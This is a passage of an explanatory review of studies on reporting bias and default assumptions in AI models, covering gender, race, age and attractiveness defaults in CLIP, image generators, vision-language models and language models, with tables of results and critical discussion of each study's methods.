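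Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the necessary knowledge but don't apply it. They took answers in which four of the models had noticed the problem but gone along with the request anyway, then asked those models about the same facts without the surrounding story. All four answered correctly more than 90% of the time. But this is weak evidence, because the models had already mentioned the problem in their first answers. The test left out answers that showed no sign of noticing it, which made up 31% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers and 60% of DeepSeek-R1's. A test on all the requests provides better support. Telling two models to check first whether the task was possible raised their scores substantially.

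Neither study traces the error to training text, so reporting bias may not be the cause. But the error resembles those that reporting bias produces, because the models give too much weight to what someone mentioned and not enough to what was too obvious to mention.

### Positions, numbers, negation and time in pictures

Models that learn from captioned pictures show the clearest limits of scale. Kamath and colleagues tested the four kinds of information that captions tend to leave out, using multiple-choice questions for most models:

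- **Positions:** 412 photographs of two household objects, with captions that differ only in "on", "under", "left of" or "right of".
- **Counting:** 507 pictures of two to ten objects.
- **Negation:** 800 pictures, each with four captions of the form "a photo of a cup that is not red", only one of which is true.
- **Time:** 200 pictures, each taken before or after an event, with one caption for each possibility.

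The table gives the percentage of correct answers. OpenCLIP is a family of public CLIP models, and the other models generate text.

| Model | Positions | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 | 11 | 25 | 50 |
| Smallest OpenCLIP | 31 | 43 | 12 | 59 |
| Same size, with translated captions added | 27 | 23 | 16 | 52 |
| Largest OpenCLIP | 28 | 59 | 13 | 52 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 38 | 47 | 33 | 73 |
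| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 62 | 49 | 28 | 75 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 88 | 84 | 41 | 81 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 98 | 86 | 56 | 84 |
| OpenAI o1 | 98 | 88 | 65 | 97 |
| People (estimate) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The OpenCLIP models scored below chance on negation because they tend to ignore the word "not". If a cup is white, a model that ignores "not" will rank "a cup that is not white" above "a cup that is not red". A model that recognises colours and shapes better can therefore score lower.

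Kamath and colleagues then compared 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on collections of 80 million to 2 billion captioned images. On ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, errors fell steeply as training used more computing power. Errors on positions and time didn't fall, and the error rate on negation stayed at around 87%. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computing power if the trend continued.

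Adding foreign captions translated into English didn't help either. The model trained with them did worse on three of the tests and slightly better on negation, where it still scored below chance. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages leave out these kinds of information. That conclusion goes further than a test of one model can support. Counting the relevant words in the translated captions would give more direct evidence.

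The companies' models in this comparison date from 2024, so their scores shouldn't be taken as current. Several of them had already almost solved the position test. Qwen2-VL had too, with only 7 billion parameters, so a model doesn't have to be huge to learn positions.

### Why scale helps with colour but not with "left of"

A possible explanation is that models can learn typical colours from indirect evidence. A language model can correct for the skew in colour words using other sentences about the same objects, and a model trained on pictures can see the colours. Black shoes and a black horse are also much the same colour, so what a model learns from one caption carries over to another. Kamath and colleagues point out that what a model learns about time doesn't carry over in this way, because "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". If captions rarely express something and the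 few examples have little in common, more captions of the same kind won't help much.

The OpenCLIP results partly fit this explanation. LAION's captions express counts far more often than the other three kinds of information, and counting was the only test on which scale clearly helped. But the pictures in the counting test came from LAION, so the models may have seen some of them during training.

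A shortage of examples can't fully explain the difficulty with positions. At the 0.1% rate estimated for LAION, 80 million captions would include about 80,000 descriptions of position and 2 billion would include about 2 million, yet this 25-fold increase made no visible difference. Positions also generalize across objects better than time does, since a cat left of a dog is arranged much like a cup left of a plate.

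The training method may be part of the problem. A batch of CLIP's training captions will rarely contain both "a cat left of a dog" and "a dog left of a cat", so the model can usually match an image with its caption by recognising the animals, and it gains little from learning "left of". Other researchers have proposed this explanation, and Kamath and colleagues see their own explanation as adding to it. LLaVA-1.5, which learns by generating text, did improve on positions when it got larger, from 38% to 62%.

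If the share of relevant examples were decisive, it should also predict which of the two open text-generating models does better on each test. Comparing the larger LLaVA-1.5 with Molmo 7B-D gives a mixed result:

| | Share of training data, LLaVA → Molmo | Score, LLaVA → Molmo |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 6.0% → 16.8% | 49% → 84% |
| Negation | 1.4% → 3.2% | 28% → 41% |
| Positions | 4.7% → 2.2% | 62% → 88% |
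| Time | 0.6% → 0.3% | 75% → 81% |

Molmo did better on all four tests, but it had a larger share of relevant examples for only two of them. Its training data also included objects' coordinates, which the estimate for positions leaves out, and the models differ in other ways. Kamath and colleagues got better evidence by giving LLaVA extra training with more counting examples, which raised its counting score by a few points.

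Indirect evidence also explains why language models could answer questions about typical colours and about lions in the ocean. But it explains only what a model can learn, not when the model will use it. A model trained to continue text learns to predict what people would write, including what they would leave out. Larger models do this better, so there is no reason to expect scale alone to remove reporting bias from the text they produce. That would explain why, when PaLM was given no examples in the prompt, its colour rankings moved closer to the book counts as the model grew.

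None of these studies directly tests the role of indirect evidence. Researchers could test it by training one language model on a body of text and another on the same text without any sentences that reveal the typical colours of certain objects. If the explanation is right, the model trained on the filtered text should do much worse on those objects, however large it is.

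## What do image models treat as a normal person or object?

Most image models that researchers have tested treat a white adult as the normal person, whether they label pictures or produce them. Their gender defaults vary much more. Several models that answer questions about pictures guess "male" when the picture doesn't indicate gender, while one of Google's generators draws women almost every time. Models also have defaults for objects, and developers can change these unintentionally by making a generator faster.

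### When is a face just "a person"?

Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, tested CLIP for markedness. They used FairFace, a collection of face photographs that online workers had sorted into seven racial or ethnic groups, two genders and nine age ranges. For each photograph, CLIP scored the caption "a photo of a person" and seven captions that each named a race or ethnicity. If the plain caption got the highest score, they counted the face as unmarked for race. Otherwise they counted it as marked, even if CLIP had picked the wrong race.

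The plain caption won for 47.9% of white faces, nearly 17% of Middle Eastern faces, and at most 5.0% of faces in each of the other groups (Black, Latino, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian).

The gap for gender was much smaller. The plain caption scored higher than both "male person" and "female person" for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. Caption writers' habits may explain this. English speakers usually write "a man" or "a woman" rather than "a person", so they mention gender for both sexes. They rarely mention race, and do so least often for white people.

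CLIP chose the plain caption, which left out age, for about 58% of people in their thirties, but for only 6.7% of people over 70 and under 1% of children under ten. It also marked women as old at a younger age than men. Among people in their fifties, it left out age for 47.4% of men but only 25.3% of women.

Another experiment suggests why the plain caption did so well for white faces. Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022), in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, blended photographs of white people with photographs of Black, Asian or Latino people in steps of 5%. CLIP's score for "Black" changed with the blend. Its average score for "white" hardly changed across the blends from a Black man's face to a white man's, and stayed almost equal to its score for "person". Across all the series of blends, scores for "person" correlated with scores for "white" at 0.60 to 0.82 and with scores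 for the other groups at 0.11 to 0.40.

Wolfe and colleagues conclude that white is CLIP's default race. A slightly different reading is that CLIP barely learned what "white" means when it describes a face, because captions so seldom use the word that way. When OpenAI tested CLIP on matching FairFace photographs to racial labels, it labeled 58.3% of white faces "white" but gave 91.3% of the other faces the expected label. Reporting bias could produce either result. OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's 400 million training images and captions, so outsiders can't check how often the captions mention race.

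CLIP also classified some of the blended faces in line with hypodescent, psychologists' term for classifying people of mixed ancestry as members of the minority group. It matched 69.7% of the half-Black, half-white women's faces to "Black" and 89.1% of the half-Asian, half-white women's faces to "Asian". The effect was weak for Black-white blends of men's faces (53.8%) and absent for the other blends of men's faces.

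These associations can affect what models write and draw. In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022), the captioning model BLIP never mentioned race when describing standardised portraits of white people, but did so for up to 36% of Asian people and 18% of Black people. Its captions were more one-sided than those of human workers, who mentioned race for about three in ten white people when describing similar portraits in ten phrases. BLIP also answered that 97% of the white people and 3% of the Asian people were American. When an early image generator guided by CLIP turned photographs of Black people into "an American person", it made their skin 35% brighter.

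### Guessing the gender of someone whose face is hidden

Newer models that describe pictures usually avoid mentioning gender when it isn't visible. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) gave four open models pictures of people at work whose faces were hidden or missing. Three of the models described nearly everyone as "the person". The fourth, a version of LLaVA, sometimes mentioned a gender, usually male.

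The researchers then asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" They used 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations. The table gives the lowest and highest rates of "male" answers among the four models:

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | "Male" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 5% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 58–88% |
| Scientist | 49% | 88–98% |
| Florist | 66% | 82–88% |
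| Librarian | 85% | 52–78% |
| Cleaner | 86% | 98% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40–73% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12–40% |

Occupational stereotypes can't explain these answers, because the models called hairdressers and cleaners male more often than pilots. A general male default explains more of them, but details of the pictures probably matter too. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made the pictures, and one person removed those with visible signs of gender but could have missed cues such as broad shoulders. Real photographs of construction workers and nurses gave similar results, but the researchers didn't test photographs of the other occupations. Forcing a guess also exaggerates small leanings, because a model that always gives its most likely answer will answer "male" every time, even if it gives that answer a probability of only 55%.

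Marin-Llobet and colleagues examined the models' internal representations to find out where the male answers came from. A vision-language model divides a picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, which it transforms in a series of layers before answering. At each layer, the researchers converted these numbers into a form comparable with the model's representations of words. They then found the 20 words closest to each patch in a balanced list of male terms, such as "father", and female terms, such as "mother". They counted a patch as female-leaning if it was closer to the female words.

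For firefighters and construction workers, the patches leaned male throughout the layers. For nurses and makeup artists, they leaned female most strongly about three-quarters of the way through, then more weakly. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, they leaned female in the middle layers, but this leaning collapsed near the end and sometimes became male. The models had therefore picked up a female association that was missing from their answers.

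The researchers found a milder form of the same late collapse in a copy of one model that hadn't yet been tuned into an assistant, so tuning seems to have strengthened the pattern rather than created it. When the model received only the name of an occupation, the female association grew stronger in the late layers, so the loss is specific to pictures.

Two interventions suggest that these associations affect the answers. Removing a gender-related component from the middle layers made "female" answers rarer, and adding a female one changed "male" answers to "female". A random change of the same kind had neither effect. However, the patch scores depend on the method that makes patches comparable with words. A second method, trained on pictures with visible gender, agreed with the scores only moderately (correlation 0.52).

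The study doesn't settle why the default is male. People often assume that an unspecified person is male, and if they also tend to write "a man" in captions for distant or covered figures, those captions could contribute to the default. Researchers could test this by comparing captions of such figures with information about who was in the picture.

### Opposite genders from the same four phrases

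Balestri's audit of Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, which the first section introduced, found that more than 96% of 3,200 people looked white to face-analysis software. Women made up 93.7% of Gemini's people but only 29.4% of GPT Image's. The table shows the share of women for each phrase:

| Prompt | Gemini | GPT Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
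| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |

Ranking the four phrases by the share of women in the images gives the same order for both generators, from "a human being" with the fewest to "someone" with the most. Two unrelated orders of four phrases would match only one time in 24, so the wording may affect both generators in the same direction, perhaps because both learned from similar captions. The share of women varied across the phrases by about 72 percentage points for GPT Image and only 13 for Gemini. But Gemini produced more women than GPT Image for every phrase, by 27 to 86 points, and that difference must come from something the companies did differently.

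Balestri suggests that Google tuned Gemini to counteract a male bias and overcorrected, while GPT Image stayed closer to its web data. The racial results don't fit this explanation well. If Google had tuned Gemini for diversity, the people in its pictures would probably vary in race, but the software labelled none of the 1,600 as Black or Asian. Tuning towards pictures that users like, different training pictures, or automatic rewriting of prompts could also explain the results. The reward-model experiments described earlier show that tuning can change the gender of the people in pictures, but they don't show what either company did.

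The figure of 96% also depends on how the software defines "white". When the prompt was "a person", 71% of Gemini's pictures fell into the third and fourth of six skin types, ordered from palest to darkest, compared with only about 6% of GPT Image's. The software still labelled almost everyone in both sets of pictures as white. Another program, or a human viewer, might put some of Gemini's people in a different group. Make-up and warm lighting can also make skin look darker than it is, which further complicates the measurement.

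### More attractive than most people

An image model's default person can be more attractive than a typical real one. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 generators, including newer ones such as GPT Image 2 and Midjourney version 8. The prompts varied race or nationality, gender and occupation but never mentioned looks. 550 Americans then rated the attractiveness of generated faces and photographs of real people on a scale from 1 to 7. The real faces averaged 3.10, and each of the 23 generators with enough ratings averaged 0.34 to 2.06 points higher.

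People's habit of leaving typical traits unsaid can't explain why image models default to attractive faces, because it would favour ordinary ones. When captions such as "a beautiful woman" single out attractive people, the pictures whose captions don't mention looks should show plainer faces on average. More likely causes are which pictures people put online and tuning towards pictures that users find appealing. Alvero and colleagues mention both, but couldn't separate them because each new model release changes many things at once.

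Alvero and colleagues also show that automatic measures can mislead. They used three programs that score attractiveness. By the programs' scores, the gap between generated and real faces shrank by more than half between versions 6 and 8 of Midjourney, but by human ratings it grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points. The programs' scores also showed little or no gap for three recent commercial generators, though people rated those generators' faces as clearly more attractive than real ones.

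For every generator, the two main programs scored faces from prompts for white people higher than faces from prompts for Black or Nigerian people. The programs themselves could be biased, so Alvero and colleagues also ran them on photographs of real people. The gaps between white and Black faces were much smaller in the photographs (0.23 and 0.38 standard deviations) than in the generated images (0.61 and 0.74). Bias in the programs therefore seems to explain only part of the difference.

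### What happens when a prompt contradicts the default?

A default would matter less if users could always override it. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they can, using groups of three prompts that describe the same scene. The first prompt leaves an attribute open, as in "a mover helping with relocation". The second adds the stereotypical value, here a man, and the third adds the opposite, a woman. The stereotypes come from two collections of sentence pairs written to test language models. They concern gender, race, age, religion, occupation and other attributes, including traits such as whether an army commander looks intimidating or kind.

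Dai and colleagues had Qwen-Image, an open image generator, draw three pictures for each prompt in 4,705 groups of prompts. Two vision-language models then rated how stereotypical each picture was. The researchers kept the 1,831 groups in which at least one model rated the neutral pictures closer to the stereotypical ones than to the opposite ones.

For these scenes, Qwen-Image showed the stereotype in 52.5% of the neutral pictures and its opposite in 5.4%. The 52.5% isn't a general rate, because the researchers chose scenes that had a default. When they generated new pictures for 300 of the scenes they had kept and 300 they had rejected, 61.2% of the kept scenes and 8.7% of the rejected ones leaned towards the stereotype. At these rates, about 29% of all the candidate scenes would lean that way, and even the candidates all came from lists of known stereotypes.

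The next table shows how often Qwen-Image drew what the prompt asked for, depending on how strong the default was:

| Neutral pictures that showed the stereotype | Success when asked for the stereotype | Success when asked for the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | about 38% | about 38% |
| One or two | 81% | about 53% |
| All three | 97% | 54% |

With the strongest defaults, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time and requests for the opposite 54%. The gap grew because requests for the stereotype succeeded more often, while the success rate of opposite requests stayed about the same. The low rates in the first row probably reflect attributes that are hard to draw or recognise, such as sexual orientation or nationality, which a picture seldom shows clearly.

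When a model had a strong default, it was more likely to draw the stereotype even when asked for the opposite. Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 31.0% of the pictures for opposite requests when all three neutral pictures had shown it, compared with 2.8% when none had. For "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man in every sampled picture. Stable Diffusion 3 showed the same pattern more strongly, drawing the stereotype in 47.6% of the pictures for opposite requests where its default was strongest. These results don't prove that the default causes the failures, because a shortage of pictures of women movers in the training data, for example, could cause both.

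Dai and colleagues also tried the neutral prompts on two newer commercial generators. On a scale from 0 to 5, a judge gave GPT Image 2 an average stereotype score of 3.49, slightly above Qwen-Image's 3.39, even though the researchers had selected the scenes using Qwen-Image's pictures. Google's Nano Banana 2 scored 3.16 but returned no picture for 21.2% of the requests. The researchers didn't test whether the two newer generators follow requests that contradict their defaults.

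The rates depend considerably on the judge. Qwen3-VL found the stereotype in 52.5% of the neutral pictures, while GPT-5.4 found it in only 37.0% and its opposite in 3.5%. GPT-5.4's rate was lower because it more often answered that a picture showed neither. The two judges almost never gave opposite answers, so they disagreed about how common the default is but not about its direction. Twelve people who rated a sample of the pictures also found the neutral ones much closer to the stereotypical ones than to the opposite ones.

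### Cars for nobody in particular

Prompts for products usually don't specify the intended buyer. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested five image generators on cars, laptops, cups and five other products. Some prompts mentioned no buyer, and others added phrases such as "for women" or "for Black people". The study generated 20 pictures for each combination, 8,000 in total. A vision-language model recorded features such as colour and shape, and the researchers compared the pictures for each group with those that had no stated buyer, on a scale from 0 (the same mix of features) to 1 (no overlap).

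Products for middle-aged people differed least from products with no stated buyer (0.222), followed by those for white people (0.234). Products for women (0.295) and elderly people (0.302) differed most. Choi and colleagues conclude that the default product resembles one for middle-aged or white buyers.

Another explanation is that some of these phrases have little effect. Shops advertise many things "for women" but few "for middle-aged people", so a generator may have learned little about the second phrase and may just draw an ordinary car. That would make middle-aged buyers unmarked, but it wouldn't mean the ordinary car was designed with them in mind. The results for race are harder to interpret because "white" and "black" are also colours. Qwen-Image drew white cars for white people and black backpacks for Black people.

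Two generators drew menstrual cups when prompted with "cup for women". People don't need to specify that a drinking cup is for women, so the phrase mostly refers to a different kind of cup.

Choi and colleagues also report that in 26.6% of cases, all 20 pictures had the same value for a feature, such as rose gold laptops for women. The features included whether text appeared on the product or in the background, so some of these cases may just be sets of 20 pictures without text. The percentage therefore doesn't measure how often the generators repeated a stereotype.

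### Faster generators, different colours

Developers often replace a slow image generator with a faster version that needs only a few steps per picture. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 of these faster versions with their slower originals. The prompts used 48 objects and four wordings, and each generator drew 64 pictures per prompt. A vision-language model then sorted the pictured objects into eleven colours.

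Yin and colleagues measured the difference by adding up the size of the change in each colour's share and halving the total. For example, if 60% of the slow generator's cars were grey and 40% red, and the fast one reversed these shares, the shift would be 0.20. Two small samples from the same generator can also differ by chance, so they subtracted an estimate of this chance difference. After this correction, the average shift ranged from 0.054 to 0.303, depending on the fast version. A shift of 0.303 means that roughly 30% of the objects would need a different colour to restore the original mix.

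Two fast versions of Stable Diffusion XL drew fewer grey objects and more in warm colours, while a fast version of FLUX, another generator, did the opposite. Stating the colour in the prompt removed 74% to 90% of the colour shift in the five versions tested this way. Human ratings put the fast versions in the same order, but common measures of picture quality hardly predicted the shifts. A developer could confirm that a fast version makes good pictures without noticing that its defaults have changed.

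When developers speed up an image generator, its defaults may change even though the captions behind the original stay the same. A default in the faster version therefore may not come from the captions alone. An audit of the slow version also doesn't necessarily apply to the fast one that most people use.

Colour changed more than background or lighting, and the camera's viewpoint changed least, possibly because generators settle these details at different stages. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about a picture using Stable Diffusion 3.5's internal activations while the generator was still removing noise. After 6 of 28 steps, the language model could answer many questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint. Its answers about colour, texture, clothes and hair improved much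 more in later steps. If colours are still unsettled late in the process, changing the number of steps might affect colour more than it affects viewpoint. However, the study didn't test faster generators, and poor early answers don't prove that a detail is still unsettled.

### Which comparison is the right one?

Whether a default counts as skewed depends on the comparison. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) tested four versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, half historically male and half historically female. Software classified 76.4% of the people in 8,000 pictures as men. Women make up about half of the US workforce in these jobs if each occupation counts equally, so the models drew far too few women by that standard. The share of men was 77% for the oldest version, rose to 81% for the third and fell to 70% for the newest.

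The comparison can be much less clear for individual occupations, because one label can cover jobs with very different shares of women. The generators Gupta and Brown tested drew women in 8% to 20% of the pictures of cleaners. In US statistics, women make up about 29% of janitors and building cleaners but 89% of maids and housekeepers. A generator that drew 20% women would be 9 percentage points too low by the first standard and 69 by the second. Gupta and Brown used an average of 46% as their standard. "Scientist" is similarly broad, since women make up about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists. But at most 18% of the scientists the generators drew were women, which is low even for physicists.

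Small samples can also make generators look more sensitive to wording than they are. Gupta and Brown report that the share of men varied more between wordings in newer versions, with the average standard deviation rising from 9.6 to 13.3 percentage points. But they had only 20 pictures for each wording, and if a generator drew men half the time for every wording, independent samples of that size would have a standard deviation of about 11 points by chance alone. They reused the same starting noise for each wording, which may reduce this variation, but the increase is still weak evidence of greater sensitivity. The differences between Balestri's four phrases are much more convincing because there were 400 pictures for each phrase.

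An even split, the workforce and the training pictures are all reasonable standards for judging a generator's pictures. Comparing the pictures with an even split shows whether the generator favours one group, and comparing them with workforce figures shows whether they match the people who do each job. Only a comparison with the training pictures and their captions can show how much reporting bias contributes. Seshadri and colleagues made that comparison for early versions of Stable Diffusion, but outsiders can't make it for Gemini or GPT Image.

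## Which defaults appear in what language models write?

Unlike a photorealistic picture, a sentence can leave out a person's age and skin tone, so markedness can show up in generated text in two ways. If a prompt leaves a character's identity open, the model may use the unmarked one, for example by calling a bear "he". If the prompt states a marked identity, the model may mention it repeatedly, for example by filling an Asian woman's self-description with references to her heritage.

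### Why is the bear a "he"?

Stories about talking animals are a good test of gender defaults because "the bear said" doesn't indicate a gender. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) gave six language models a line in which an animal says something such as "I must go to the river" and asked for up to three more sentences. They used seven animals, four destinations and several randomness settings, which produced 23,800 stories. A program then identified the pronouns that referred to the animal.

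In 57.2% of the stories, the models called the animal "it" or just repeated its name. Another 9,673 stories had a male animal and 513 had a female one, so 95% of the animals with a gender were male. The last column of the table gives this share for each model. The bottom row comes from an earlier survey in which 1,327 people continued almost the same line.

| Writer | No gender | Male | Female | Male share of gendered stories |
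|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |

People also favoured male animals, but most of the models favoured them much more strongly. The people were readers of a data journalism site who chose to take part, so they may not be typical, and they wrote only about the river. In the models' river stories, 31.6% of the animals were male and 2.8% female. The models' stories had roughly a fifth fewer male animals than people's stories and four-fifths fewer female ones.

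Finkley and colleagues conclude that neutral wording can hide a male bias and reduce the number of female characters. The comparison between models and people supports this conclusion, unlike the differences between models. OLMo 3 left gender unspecified most often but had the second-highest share of female animals, while GPT-5.1 specified it most often and had a smaller share.

It is also unclear why the models used so much neutral wording. Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers tuned the models to avoid gender, although the team chose to test animals partly because they expected that developers had not tuned how models write about them. A simpler explanation for some of the neutral wording is that English speakers often call an animal "it".

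The choice of animal affected the character's gender more than the destination or the randomness setting did. Each animal appeared in 3,400 stories, but the bear was female in only 8 of its stories, the dog in 19 and the rabbit in 43. Cats, which people often associate with femininity, made up over half of the female characters, but the models gave the cat no gender in 81.7% of its stories.

### Words for people and words for men

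Web text has a similar male bias in words that should apply to everyone. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* (Bailey, Williams and Cimpian, 2022) used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise the contexts a word appears in. The similarity between two words is close to 1 if they always appear in the same contexts and close to 0 if their contexts are unrelated. For example, "scientist" scores 0.77 with "researcher" and 0.04 with "instead".

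The embeddings came from more than 630 billion words of web pages. Bailey and colleagues compared 30 words for people, such as "someone" and "humanity", with 36 words for men and 38 for women. The words for people were closer to the words for men, by 0.017 on average. This difference is almost half a standard deviation, which psychologists count as a medium-sized effect. It remained when the researchers removed words such as "he" that writers sometimes use for a person of unknown gender. Words for men were not significantly more common than words for women, so a surplus of text about men doesn't explain the difference.

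Words for women were closer to personality traits that people consider typical of women, such as "compassionate", than to traits they consider typical of men, such as "brave". Words for men were about equally close to both. This asymmetry fits the idea that "man" can stand for people in general while "woman" has a narrower meaning.

Reporting bias could produce this pattern if writers call a group of men "people" but a group of women "women". Bailey and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and others are possible. For instance, words for men and words for people may both occur often in writing about politics or work. *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026), a study of two collections of fiction, found a similar lean. "Person" and "people" mostly stayed neutral, but they leaned masculine about twice as often as feminine (14.9% against 7.5% in one collection and 11.4% against 5.1% in the other).

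### What a nurse can reveal

The animals could be male because models treat male as the default for any character, or because the default depends on the category, as the phrase "male nurse" suggests. A story about a nurse can distinguish these explanations, since a general male default would produce a male nurse and a category-dependent default would produce a female one.

Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, for a short, realistic love story about a nurse. In some versions, Rios-Sialer also supplied the opening words and had the model continue from there. Each version produced 201 stories. Three other language models then judged the nurse's gender and whether the couple was of the same sex, and the table averages their verdicts:

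| Opening words | Male nurse | Female nurse | Same-sex couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 72.6% | 0.0% |
| "At the altar, the nurse and" | 2.3% | 91.7% | 3.3% |
| "At the altar, the nurse and her partner" | 0.7% | 99.2% | 0.7% |
| "At the altar, the nurse and their partner" | 3.5% | 79.1% | 0.7% |
| "At the altar, the nurse and his partner" | 86.7% | 11.6% | 19.9% |

When given no opening words, the model wrote about a female nurse over 40 times as often as a male one. The default therefore depends on the category, at least for this model. It also exceeds the real imbalance: about 98% of the model's nurses were women, excluding those judged to be neither gender, compared with 87% of nurses in the US workforce.

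The nurse was sometimes a woman even after the words "his partner". In one such story, Marcus falls in love with Sarah, the nurse, whose uniforms hang over a chair and whose shift starts at 6 a.m. The grammar barely allows this, since "his" could refer to Marcus, but few readers would expect that reading.

Stating that the nurse was a man, the marked value, changed more than the nurse's gender, since almost a fifth of these stories were about a same-sex couple. The word "partner" can't explain this by itself, because "her partner" almost never led to a same-sex couple. Rios-Sialer concludes that the model associates male nurses with same-sex relationships.

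One occupation and one old model can't show how common such defaults are. The vision-language models described earlier behaved differently when researchers forced them to guess the gender of people whose faces were hidden, and mostly called hairdressers and cleaners male. A model may default to female for some occupations and male for others, or its answers may depend on the task.

### How to find the words that set a group apart

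When a prompt states an identity, researchers can check what else the model writes about the person. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, developed a method for this called Marked Words. It doesn't need a list of known stereotypes, and it works as follows:

1. Ask a model to describe someone from a particular group, as in "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." Cheng and colleagues collected 2,700 descriptions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, covering 15 combinations of race or ethnicity and gender.
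2. Choose an unmarked group for each attribute. They chose white for race and man for gender.
3. For each word, compare its odds of appearing in the group's descriptions with its odds in the unmarked group's descriptions. Word counts from the other descriptions steady the estimates for rare words.
4. Keep the words whose difference is too large to put down to chance.
5. For a combination such as "Asian woman", keep only the words that pass this test against both the white descriptions and the men's descriptions.

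The fourth step uses a z-score:

z = (log odds in the group's texts − log odds in the unmarked group's texts) / standard error

The method keeps words with a z-score above 1.96. Suppose "petite" makes up 20 of 10,000 words about Asian women and 2 of 10,000 words about white people. Without the adjustment for rare words, the difference in log odds is 2.3 and the standard error is about 0.74. Dividing the first by the second gives a z-score of 3.1, so the method keeps "petite".

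The words that stood out for Asian women included "petite" and "delicate". "Strength" and "resilience" stood out for Black women, and "heritage" and "culture" for several nonwhite groups. The words that stood out for white people mostly described their appearance, such as "blonde" and "freckles". When the models wrote stories instead, the only words that stood out for the unmarked groups, apart from the labels themselves, were "town" and "shop". Stories about Asian people featured martial arts.

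A fixed list of stereotypes would have missed much of this. GPT-3.5 used more words from one list of stereotypes about Black people, such as "tall" and "athletic", when describing white people than when describing Black people.

Some of the words contradict stereotypes but may still reinforce them. In GPT-3.5's descriptions, "independent" stood out only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people. Cheng and colleagues suspect these words came from attempts to reduce bias. They point out that mentioning a quality only for groups that have historically lacked it can suggest it is unexpected in them. Readers drew a similar inference from the remark that Anahita meant it when she thanked her boss.

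Researchers can't use the method to discover which group is unmarked, because they have to choose one first. Cheng and colleagues based their choice on earlier evidence about English web text and models trained on it, including the finding about "people" and men. Their choice is reasonable for descriptions of Americans in general, but "man" would be a poor choice of unmarked group for descriptions of nurses. Later researchers have often kept the same two groups. *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Xu et al., 2026), for example, uses them to study which products a model recommends to different people.

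### Names and interviews

How a prompt conveys an identity affects how much the model writes about it. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), Lutz, Sen and colleagues had five open models describe themselves as people with 15 combinations of race and gender. The prompts gave each identity as a label ("a Hispanic woman"), with the category named ("a person of gender 'female'"), or through a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"). They also varied in format, telling the model who it was, asking it to think of such a person, or having it continue an interview.

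All five models used the fewest marked words when prompts used names and interviews. These prompts also reduced the share of Black characters described in terms of resilience or strength, and the share of non-white characters described in terms of heritage or culture. Some models switched away from English when playing Hispanic people in response to explicit labels, but this rarely happened with names.

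Names may reduce stereotyping partly because they are weaker clues to identity than explicit labels. The models sometimes took surnames common among Black Americans to be French, and a model that doesn't recognize the intended identity can't stereotype it. Another test suggests that names aren't better in every way. It compared the models' survey answers with those of real Americans from each group, using a distance that is 0 for identical answers. For the model that matched people best, the average distance with names was 0.14 in every format, but with explicit labels in an interview format it was 0.12.

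The interview format is more surprising, because the identity can be just as explicit there. The interviewer asks about race, and the character replies, "My race is Black." One possible reason is that volunteering information suggests the speaker finds it remarkable, while answering a question doesn't. Lutz and colleagues didn't test this, but they could by comparing the interview with a conversation in which the character mentions their race without being asked.

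### The same essay from different students

A model's focus on a person's identity can affect the quality of the help it gives them. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, give feedback on 600 essays by eighth-grade students in the United States. The models received each essay several times, once with a basic prompt that didn't describe the student and then with versions that added a sentence such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is White".

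Feedback for supposedly Black students contained more praise and more words such as "powerful", "perspective" and "systemic", but fewer words such as "evidence", "claim" and "unclear", which usually come with criticism a student can use. The models more often brought up family and the rules of English for supposedly Hispanic students, and concentrated on argument and evidence for supposedly white students. The essays were identical, so the added sentence must have caused the differences.

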